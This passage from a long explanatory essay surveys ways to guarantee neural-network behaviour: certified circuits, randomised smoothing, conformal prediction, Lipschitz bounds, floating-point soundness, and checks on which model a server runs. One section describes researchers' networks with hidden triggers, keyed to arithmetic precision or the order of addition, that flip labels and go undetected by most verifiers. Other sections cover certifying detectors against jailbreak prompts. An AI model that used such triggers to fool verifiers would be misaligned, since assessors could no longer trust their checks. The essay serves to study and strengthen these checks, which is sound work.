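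The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical one. If a hundred unrelated errors are each +1 or −1, their total is typically around 10 in size, but it can reach 100. Layers can widen this gap. If each of ten layers could double an error, a proof would have to allow for a 1,024-fold increase, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice.

To avoid this, a proof needs a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason that people could understand. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, but the result would no longer be a proof. Their networks had one layer and lacked the blocks of ordinary units that make up much of a language model, so this problem is likely to be worse in larger systems.

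### Rerunning a strategy and transferring a proof

Gross and colleagues' results for 151 seeds do not amount to one proof about every network trained this way. Each proof has two parts. The general argument covers every network M of the same design and shows that

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

A proof about a single network can have two parts. One is a general argument involving C, a fixed calculation on the network's weights. The other is the number that results from running C on that network. The general argument also applies to a new network, but an assessor has to run C again to get the new number.

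For the 34-million-operation strategy, C gave 95.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. This is good statistical evidence that C would give a similar number for a 152nd network, but there is no guarantee for that network until someone runs the calculation on it.

The two parts match the entailment and conformity steps. If the description is "a network of this design for which C gives at least 95%", the general argument proves once that every network that fits it is at least 95% accurate, and running C shows whether a given network fits. Both steps are easy here, but the conformity step needs each network's weights. The description also leaves out accurate networks for which C gives a low number, as the interval method does for the two-unit network.

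C was useful for all 151 networks because they used much the same mechanism. A calculation designed around one mechanism may give a low limit for a network that solves the task another way. The limit would still be valid, but an assessor would need a different strategy to find out how accurate the network is.

A proof about one network can also apply to another if the assessor compares the two directly. If a verifier proves that one network's output is at least 0.2 over some range of inputs, and that a second network's output never differs from it by more than 0.1 over that range, then the second network's output is at least 0.1 there. The file format that VNN-COMP introduced in 2026 allows a property to refer to more than one network. Comparing two networks can be as hard as verifying one, but it may be easier if one is a slightly altered copy of the other.

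### Certified circuits

Researchers have also tried to certify the explanation itself. The circuit a search finds often depends on the examples used. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) keep only the components that a search would still select after small changes to these examples.

Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Start with a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles.
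2. Make 1,000 random subsets by deleting each example with probability p.
3. Search for a circuit in each subset.
4. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, with an allowance for sampling error. Exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise withhold judgement. The circuit consists of the components kept.

The guarantee covers up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

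r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For image networks, Anani and colleagues normally use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. With larger sets of examples, they reach r values up to 59. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

The formula works because a random subset often omits the edited examples. With p = 0.6, a single edited example has a 60% chance of being deleted, in which case the edit doesn't affect the search. The edit can therefore lower a component's share of the circuits by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%. Two edits could lower it to 31%, so they are not covered.

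The formula guarantees that most subsets will still favour the same decision. This is slightly weaker than the guarantee Anani and colleagues state, that the certified circuit stays the same. Suppose the search always selects a component unless one particular new photograph is present, and adding that photograph lowers the component's share from 100% to 60%. Most subsets still select the component, but 60% is below the 95% threshold, so the method would now leave it out of the circuit.

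The certificate covers changes in the examples but not changes in the network, such as training it from another seed. It also doesn't show that the circuit is the real mechanism, because a search that ignored the examples and always returned the same wrong circuit would receive a perfect certificate.

The circuits did have practical advantages. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, they matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits with 58% fewer connections. In an image network, the average accuracy of the circuits for individual classes rose from 83% to 95%, while their size fell by about half.

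In the image experiments, Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%. The circuits do not describe how the full network responds to these photographs, though they may well contain the features that matter for each class.

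Anani and colleagues contrast their method with that of Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), who use a verifier to prove that a fixed circuit remains faithful when the inputs change slightly. Such a proof is closer to what a safety guarantee needs, because it concerns the relationship between the circuit and the network. So far the verifier method works only for small networks that classify digits, small pictures or traffic signs.

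### Proofs over sets of weights

A verifier can also prove something about many networks at once by giving each weight a range instead of a fixed value. Ladner and colleagues mention one competition tool, NNV, whose latest version handles changes to weights as well as inputs.

The interval method also works for families of networks. Suppose the one-unit network computes y = ReLU(wx), where w is anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 and x is between 0 and 1. Then wx lies between 0 and 1.1, and so does y. This one calculation bounds y for infinitely many networks. For a new network, the conformity step only has to check that the weight is within the range, so nobody has to repeat the calculation.

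Interval arithmetic again gives loose limits for the two-unit network. If the weights can range from 1.9 to 2.1 and from 0.9 to 1.1, instead of being exactly 2 and 1, it shows only that y lies between −1.1 and 2.1. Keeping each unit's output as a formula in x shows that y is x multiplied by a number between 0.8 and 1.2. Since x is between 0 and 1, y lies between 0 and 1.2.

Such a proof is useful when a network's weights may change slightly, for example when a company stores them with fewer digits. As the allowed ranges widen or the network gets deeper, the set soon includes networks that behave very differently. In a chain of ten units with weights between 0.9 and 1.1, an input of 1 can produce any output from 0.35 to 2.59. Networks in the set actually produce these outputs, so a better verifier could not narrow the range.

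Ranges of weights are a poor way to describe networks trained from different seeds. The parity network computes p = max(0, a − b) and q = max(0, b − a), then adds them. Another network could behave identically but have these two units in the opposite order. The first unit's weights on a and b would then be 1 and −1 in one network and −1 and 1 in the other. Any set of ranges that includes both networks also includes one in which both units' weights on a and b are 0. That network ignores a and b and outputs the third bit, so it gives the wrong answer on the input 100. It is therefore impossible to prove that every network in the set computes parity, even though both of the original networks do.

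Putting the units in a matching order before comparing the weights would solve this case. It would not be enough for the 30 parity networks that He, Wu and colleagues trained, because the smallest circuit had two units in some networks and three or four in others.

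## Guarantees that hold whatever the internals

Some guarantees cover systems that have nothing in common internally, whereas a proof over a range of weights covers only networks with almost the same weights. Designers obtain these broader guarantees by adding noise to the input, setting a cutoff based on past cases, or limiting the weights, and the proofs rely only on these additions.

### Randomised smoothing

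An attacker can usually fool an image classifier by changing a picture so slightly that it looks the same to a person but gets a different label. Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a steadier one. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, labels each with the original classifier, and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how steady the result is. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the leading label with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed label then stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

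R = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixel values. If these values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could move one value from its minimum to its maximum, or a thousand values by about 0.03 each.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is about 1.28, so the radius R is about 0.64. If p rises to 0.99, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

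An example shows why the proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internals. Suppose the noisy copies form a cloud centred on the picture, and the classifier labels 90% of this cloud "cat". Altering the picture moves the cloud without changing its shape, and the classifier still gives each point the same label. The share labelled "cat" can therefore fall only because the cloud has moved away from the "cat" points.

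The fall is largest for a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change, with "cat" on the side the cloud is leaving. With σ = 0.5, this boundary must be 0.64 from the original picture for 90% of the cloud to be on the "cat" side. After a change of 0.5, 61% of the cloud is still on that side. After a change of 0.7, only 45% is, so "cat" has lost its majority. Any other classifier that labels 90% of the original cloud "cat" will label at least as much of the cloud "cat" after a change of the same size.

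The entailment step therefore covers every possible classifier. The radius is the largest that p alone can guarantee, because the classifier with the flat boundary fits the same description and fails just beyond that radius.

The conformity step, showing that p is high enough, takes many samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, because p could still be slightly below 1.

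The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, and a tiny change to the input may still change the original classifier's label. In practice, a program has to estimate the majority from a limited number of copies and abstains if the vote is too close. An attacker may therefore be able to force it to abstain even within the certified radius.

Noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. These are some of the results on ImageNet:

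| Radius | Noise σ | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

The original classifier was a ResNet-50, the design that averaged 75.9% without noise in the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues.

A certified label may still be wrong. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong on nearby inputs (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). The last column of the table counts only correct labels, but an assessor can calculate it only for pictures whose correct labels are known.

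### Smoothing for language models

Normal noise does not suit text, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Researchers instead hide or replace tokens at random.

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, and a detector of harmful requests receives a random five of them each time. If an attacker replaces one token, 25% of the draws include the replacement. The detector's input is unchanged in the other 75%, so its chance of flagging the prompt can fall by at most 25 percentage points. If it flagged the original 90% of the time, it still flags the altered prompt at least 65% of the time, and the majority verdict stays the same. If the attacker replaces two tokens, the chance could fall by about 45 points, and the majority verdict might change. Anani and colleagues used similar reasoning to certify circuits against changes in the examples.

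In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculated such certificates for detectors that receive prompts with some tokens randomly replaced. An attack changes the probabilities of the possible noisy prompts. The worst possible detector first flags the noisy prompts whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor, and continues until the original probabilities of the flagged prompts add up to the real detector's flagging rate on the original prompt. If this worst detector would still flag the attacked prompt often enough, the real one would too.

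On a collection of harmful requests, the researchers certified a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens, without needing the model's weights, which OpenAI has not published. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached an average of 6.41 tokens, but in an easier setting where the attacker could alter only the end of the prompt. These are small changes compared with rewriting a sentence. The certificates also cover only the detector's verdict, not what a language model would do with a prompt that the detector let through.

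Some certificates for language models depend on an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in the prompt. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a limit on the probability that an attack still succeeds. This may be more realistic, but the guarantee depends on evidence about attacks, and a new attack may not fit that evidence.

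Noise can also make a language model less useful. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, trained Llama-3 to cope with prompts that have missing tokens. They report that it kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that scramble characters. Training can therefore reduce the usefulness lost to smoothing, though the proof also holds for an untrained classifier.

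### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single one and guarantees a limit on how often that set leaves out the correct answer.

The method needs a score that is higher when an answer fits the model's output less well. For multiple-choice questions, this can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer. Suppose an assessor has 99 questions with known answers and accepts an error level of 10%:

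1. Calculate the score of the correct answer to each of the 99 questions.
2. Take the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. In general, with m questions and an error level α, use the score in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.8, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. When a model gives four answers probabilities of 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%, the set contains the first two.

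The set contains the correct answer to a new question with probability at least 90%. The proof requires the 100 questions, old and new, to be exchangeable, which means every order is equally likely. They are exchangeable if they are all random draws from the same source.

If we rank the scores of all 100 correct answers, including the unknown one, and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, at most 89 of the old scores are below it, so the 90th smallest old score is above it and the correct answer is in the set. Ties can only increase the probability that the set contains the correct answer.

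The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how accurate it is. If a model always gives each of four answers a probability of 25%, every score is 0.75, so the cutoff is 0.75 and the set always contains all four answers. That set always includes the correct answer, but it is useless because it rules none of them out. A better model has the same guarantee with smaller sets.

The 90% is an average over all questions. If 80% of the questions are easy and their sets always contain the correct answer, the sets could miss the correct answer to half of the hard questions and still reach 90% overall. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration questions and no ties, the true rate for the cutoff from any one sample typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

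Researchers have adapted the method to longer answers. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes conformal factuality, which splits a model's response into separate claims, gives each a risk score, and removes those above a calibrated cutoff. The aim is for a chosen share of the filtered responses to contain no false claims. A filter could achieve this by removing every claim, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the remaining text is helpful.

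The guarantee can fail if the calibration cases come from a different source from the cases being tested. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated a filter on claims generated by GPT-4, then tested it on responses from Qwen3-4B. Factuality sometimes fell below the target, especially when the target was high. The effect differed between models, so success with one model is not evidence that the same calibration will work for another.

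### Changing the settings after calibration

A guarantee can fail when the way a model runs changes, even if the weights and the kind of questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models with twelve combinations of quantisation and temperature settings. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits. Raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities, and lowering it makes them more extreme.

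For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers and prefers the wrong one. At a temperature of 2, it might give the right answer a probability of 27%, for a score of 0.73. With the same internal numbers, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the probability to 1.8% and raise the score to 0.98. A cutoff of 0.9 would include the right answer only at the higher temperature.

The researchers fixed one low-temperature setting for use and varied the setting for calibration. On MMLU-Pro, which has difficult multiple-choice questions, the sets contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time when the two settings matched. That rate averaged 63.9% with the other eleven calibration settings and 50.8% with the worst one for each model. On CommonsenseQA, which has easier questions, the figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%. For other combinations of model and task, the rate barely changed or exceeded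 the target, and the researchers could not predict which combinations would fail.

The theorem remains true, but the new scores are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The model's internals can be anything, as long as the assessor calibrates and uses the system in the same way.

An assessor who doesn't know which setting a company will use can list the possible settings, calibrate each one separately, and apply the highest cutoff. A higher cutoff never removes an answer from a set, so this guarantees at least 90% coverage for every setting on the list. In the experiments, it restored the target coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. The guarantee does not cover settings the assessor left off the list.

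### Constraints built into the architecture

Designers can also restrict the network itself so that it has a certain property whichever of the allowed weights it uses. In a monotone network, for example, raising an input can never lower the output. A simple way to build one is to forbid negative weights between units and use only functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. Then, if an input rises, every unit in the first layer rises or stays the same, and so does every unit in each later layer.

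Suppose such a network reads a temperature and a pressure and sounds an alarm when its output exceeds a threshold. If it sounds the alarm in a test at 80 degrees, it must also do so at every higher temperature with the same pressure, so that one test covers all of those inputs. An assessor can complete the conformity step by checking only the signs of the weights and which functions the network uses, without finding out how it combines its inputs.

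A monotone network can't perform some tasks, however it is trained. For example, it can't compute the parity of two bits, which is 1 for the input 10 and 0 for the input 11, because raising the second bit lowers the correct output. A monotone alarm may also be wrong at 80 degrees, and the constraint can then make it wrong at other temperatures.

Another approach limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A function has a Lipschitz bound L if changing its input by a distance d changes its output by at most Ld. Multiplying the bounds of a network's layers gives a bound for the whole network. A linear layer's bound is the greatest factor by which it can stretch an input, and ReLU has a bound of 1. If every layer has a bound of 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is.

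A classifier usually gives each label a score and chooses the highest. If the network has a Lipschitz bound L, Brau and colleagues' certificate is

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L)

The √2 is needed because a change can lower the highest score and raise the second-highest at the same time. If the scores are 3 and 1 and L is 1, the label stays the same within a radius of about 1.41. The calculation requires only one run of the network, compared with the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used for smoothing. The result is certain if L is correct and the arithmetic is exact.

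Smoothing gives any classifier a similar limit. Cohen and colleagues mention a later proof that Φ<sup>−1</sup> of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ. With σ = 0.5, this value can fall by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input. If it starts at 1.28, it cannot reach 0, where the vote is tied, within a distance of 0.64, the same radius as before.

Almost any ordinary network without attention has a Lipschitz bound, but it may be too large to be useful. Multiplying the layers' bounds assumes that every layer stretches the input as much as it can, which rarely happens, so the result is sound but may be very loose, as with bound propagation. Designers therefore have to keep the bounds small during training.

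A small network can have a tight Lipschitz bound with little loss of accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained two image classifiers to about 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound remained more accurate when the researchers altered the pictures to cause errors.

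Accuracy fell much more for language models. Standard attention has no overall Lipschitz bound, so the researchers had to modify it. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token in internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. When they loosened the constraints until the accuracies matched, the bound rose to 10<sup>264</sup>, which rules out almost nothing.

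The model with this enormous bound was less erratic than the bound allows. In one batch of text, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. A better calculation might therefore give a smaller bound for the same network. But measuring one batch does not show how large activations can get on other inputs, so it cannot replace a proof.

### What makes these guarantees possible

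Each of these methods connects a system's answers on tested inputs to its answers on untested ones, which an ordinary test record does not do. Smoothing bases each answer on many noisy copies of the input, and the copies of nearby inputs overlap. With monotone weights, an alarm that sounds at 80 degrees also sounds at every higher temperature. A Lipschitz bound limits how much any two outputs can differ, based on the distance between their inputs. Conformal prediction relies only on old and new cases coming from the same source, so its guarantee holds only on average and fails if the source changes.

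The connection must follow from something the designer controls or an assessor can check. Smoothing also depends on test results, but the designer generates the noise and knows its exact distribution, so the assessor can estimate p without guessing what real users will do. Limits enforced outside a model can also hold for any model. For example, if a bank's software rejects every transfer above £1,000, no model that works through it can make a larger one.

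These properties are easy to state in terms of distances, ranks or amounts. All of the methods still require specifying what a system should do. For instance, a smoothed lie detector may give stable results even if it cannot detect lies.

### Bounding what an explanation leaves out

Explanations of a mechanism usually leave out most of the network, and assessors rarely have a limit on how much the omitted parts can affect the output. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research programme to find such limits by adapting renormalisation, the method physicists use to explain universality.

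Their ideal method would take a network's features, a behaviour to predict and an acceptable error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on that behaviour, and a bound ε on how much the behaviour could change if the discarded features changed while the retained ones stayed fixed.

Suppose a network's output is 3u + 0.01v, where u and v both lie between −1 and 1. Someone who knows only u can predict the output to within 0.01. The same is true of any network whose output is 3u plus a remainder of at most 0.01 in magnitude, whatever produces the remainder. That description would cover many implementations and still guarantee that each one's output is within 0.01 of 3u.

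Gross and colleagues assumed the worst case for unexplained errors in their proofs, which often made such limits too loose to be useful. Greenspan and colleagues hope to find a separation of scales in networks, meaning that small-scale details can vary within some range without noticeably changing large-scale behaviour. Such a separation would be a reason to expect the combined errors to stay small.

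The paper sets out a research agenda rather than a working method. It gathers theoretical results, many of them about idealised networks, and examples of networks that seem to process information at several scales. For instance, diffusion models, which generate images from noise, form the overall composition first and the finer details later. The researchers propose a toy model for studying separation of scales and a general tool for extracting features from real networks, but leave both to future work.

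They expect the first guarantees to hold only in toy models or under restricted conditions. They also think a probabilistic bound is more achievable than a strict limit on the effect of every discarded component. The difference matters for safety because an attacker can search for the rare cases that a probabilistic bound allows.

If networks had something like universality in physics, their important features would stay much the same after small changes in data, initial weights or design. Greenspan and colleagues point out that nothing requires networks to have this structure. To meet Freeborn's criterion, researchers would also need a reason for calling a change small other than that the features survived it.

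It may also be hard to decide which features are safe to discard. Physicists call a quantity "dangerously irrelevant" if it shrinks as a description becomes coarser but still affects large-scale behaviour. The extra unit d in the parity network causes a similar problem. A method that discards units that vary little might remove d, even though d reverses the answer on 111. A guarantee for that network needs an upper limit on d's effect, however little d usually varies.

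## From the assessed model to the systems that run

Even a tight limit on what an explanation leaves out would apply only to a mathematical model of the network. People use the network on a computer that rounds numbers, serves many users at once and passes text through other software. A guarantee about the model covers this running system only if the two match closely enough, and showing this is part of the conformity step.

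### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can guarantee how a program will perform by proving something about it. He was attacking program verification, the field that tries to prove programs correct. In 1989 Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reported a summary of the argument by three critics, Bevier, Smith and Young:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee mathematically how a program will perform.
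2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which machines cannot execute, but not for programs, which machines can execute.
3. People gain little and may lose much by looking for guarantees that do not exist.

Fetzer called the summary reasonable, provided the first point described his opponents' view. His reason for the second was that a proof can settle the properties of an algorithm, which is abstract, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical system. People can learn how physical systems behave only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof.

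Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) replied in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had attacked a straw man. They said that researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs, and had applied formal methods beyond abstract programs, to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that these systems are physical things too, and argued that only inconclusive methods apply to them.

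Bevier, Smith and Young thought the gap could become too small to matter if engineers modelled a computer down to its logic gates. A physical AND gate does not always behave like the mathematical function, but they argued that anyone who denies a useful relation between the two would have to give up physics as well. Barwise largely agreed. A proof is about a model of the computer, and people need evidence that the model fits, as they do whenever they apply mathematics to the world. He considered models of computers better than most, since people design computers and know how they work.

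Part of the dispute came from a misquotation. Barwise had quoted Hoare, a founder of the field, as saying that one can deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. A reader pointed out that Barwise had left out Hoare's phrase "in any given environment". Barwise replied that this phrase is ambiguous too, because an environment can be the program's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

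The Viper microprocessor shows how a machine can differ from the model used to verify it. The British defence ministry's researchers designed it for uses such as aviation and nuclear plant control, and its sellers marketed it as verified. Cohn explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that her proofs compared descriptions of the chip at different levels of detail. The most abstract description left out what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof based on it could show that resetting works. Cohn also found minor errors in two of the descriptions. The chips did not seem to have these errors, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. The chips could also have had faults that were absent from the descriptions, and the proofs would not have revealed them.

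Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks proofs make testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof covering all its functions, still test it. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it doesn't cover, running times, and whether the interface does what they intended.

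Fetzer was right that a guarantee about a running system needs at least one premise that no proof establishes. The proof is still useful because engineers can use it to identify the premises they have to check. For neural networks, one of these premises is about arithmetic.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits. They round after each operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In double precision, which uses 64 bits for each number,

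(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A program that sounds an alarm when the sum exceeds 0.6 would sound it after the first calculation but not after the second.

The difference between two results can also be as large as one of the numbers in the calculation. In single precision, which uses 32 bits, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, because the next number the format can hold is 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas the same calculation in double precision gives 1.

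Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, and the order, which affects rounding, depends on the software, the processor and how many inputs the machine handles at once. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding could produce counterexamples to results from two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that the problem affects all the leading verifiers they knew of. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if it bounds the output of the machine in use. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

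The sum 1 + 1 + ω − ω shows how this happens, where ω is 2<sup>53</sup>, the point beyond which double precision can no longer hold every whole number. A verifier that calculates the sum from left to right makes no rounding errors and gets the exact answer, 2. A machine that starts with ω instead loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds.

Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a few units that detect the precision or the order of addition, then change the label if they find a chosen setting. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic, with the same weights and the same test pictures. Another reacted to the order of addition. The researchers ran it with two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux, on ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics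 processors (GPUs):

| Pictures processed at once | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

On the GPU with PyTorch, processing ten pictures at once instead of one changed a network from almost always wrong to almost always right.

The researchers then gave their networks to eight verifiers, one of which they ran in three setups. None detected the trigger based on precision or the hardest trigger based on order. All detected the easiest order trigger, and four detected one of intermediate difficulty, a result Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. The hardest trigger never fired in the eight environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still detect it, since nobody can easily list every order a machine might use.

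These networks were designed to deceive, so the results do not show that rounding often changes the labels that ordinary networks assign. The results matter most when an assessor receives a network from an untrusted supplier. The assessor then cannot safely assume that the machine's output will be close to the mathematical one.

An assessor can close this gap for one environment. If the machine always adds numbers in the same order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding, interval bounds cover the machine's output too. The resulting certificate is narrower, so a company that moves the network to another chip, or changes how many inputs it processes together, may need a new proof. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

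### One prompt, eighty answers

Rounding can change a language model's output even when nobody has planted a trigger. At a temperature of 0, a model always chooses the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" was run 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

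All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City". The model generates each token from the text before it, so once two answers differ by one token, they can go on diverging.

Thinking Machines found that a server can give different results for the same request because the number of requests it processes together varies with how many other people are using it. When there are few requests, the software may split a long sum among several processor cores to keep them busy, whereas with many requests each core can do a whole sum itself. The two methods add the numbers in different orders. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines ruled this out because a GPU that repeats the same multiplication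 on the same data gets exactly the same result each time.

The researchers rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, and an improved version of the repeatable software took 42.

Exhaustive testing gives an exact guarantee only if a system always gives the same answer to the same input. An ordinary server does not do this even at temperature 0, unless other users' requests count as part of the input. The differences in this experiment were harmless because both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true. But if a model is almost equally likely to refuse a request or answer it, a rounding difference could determine which it does, so one recorded refusal would not show that it always refuses that request.

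### Checking which model a server runs

This variation also makes it harder for outsiders to check which model a company is running. A different answer to an old prompt does not prove that the company has changed the model, so they have to compare many answers statistically.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. A user collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the service being checked. The test then calculates

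agreement within the first sample + agreement within the second − 2 × agreement between them

Agreement is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If both samples come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.

Suppose each answer is a single token. The trusted copy outputs "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the service outputs "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The result is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. To decide whether this result could be chance, the user compares it with results from samples known to come from the same source.

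In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models, with a 5% rate of false alarms. The alterations included storing the weights with fewer digits and adding a hidden statistical mark to the text. The test was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected when the researchers had trained a model a little more on computer code, based on changes in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

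Gao and colleagues then checked commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 combinations of service and model, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. The test had a 5% rate of false alarms, so it would be expected to flag only one or two combinations if all 31 were faithful. Some services differed from the official model more than a completely different model would have.

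A failed test shows that the answers have changed, though the change may not affect safety. Passing is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the test compares answers one position at a time. Suppose a model answers "A A" or "B B" equally often, and a service answers "A B" or "B A" equally often. The two never give the same answer to the same prompt, but any two answers agree at one position on average, whether they come from the same source or different ones. The test adds the average agreement within each source and subtracts twice the average agreement between them, which gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. It therefore cannot distinguish the service from the model, however many answers the user collects.

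*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on sets of mathematics and science questions. A separate method, which identifies a model from characteristic features of its answers, broadly supported the results. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the questions the researchers asked.

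When a model's weights are secret, outsiders have no trusted copy to compare it with. Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same service instead. An evaluator could therefore save many answers during a safety assessment and use them later to check whether the model has changed. This would not show that the assessed version and the public version were the same to begin with.

A company can also change its model's behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that three infrastructure faults intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025) gives the details:

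- A routing error affected requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them.
- A configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 between August 25 and September 2.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It caused errors in a step that selects the most probable tokens.

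Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made users' reports confusing and the causes hard to find. Anthropic attributed the problems to infrastructure alone, so a description of the weights would have been equally accurate before, during and after the faults. A safety test in July could not have detected them.

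The compiler fault is close to what Fetzer had in mind. Paulson notes that programmers normally assume their compiler works correctly, and that somebody has to justify this assumption, by proof or otherwise.

### The software around the model

Servers that work as intended can still give very different results, because the software around the model also affects what it can do. A harness is the software that presents a task to a model, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two harnesses on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions.

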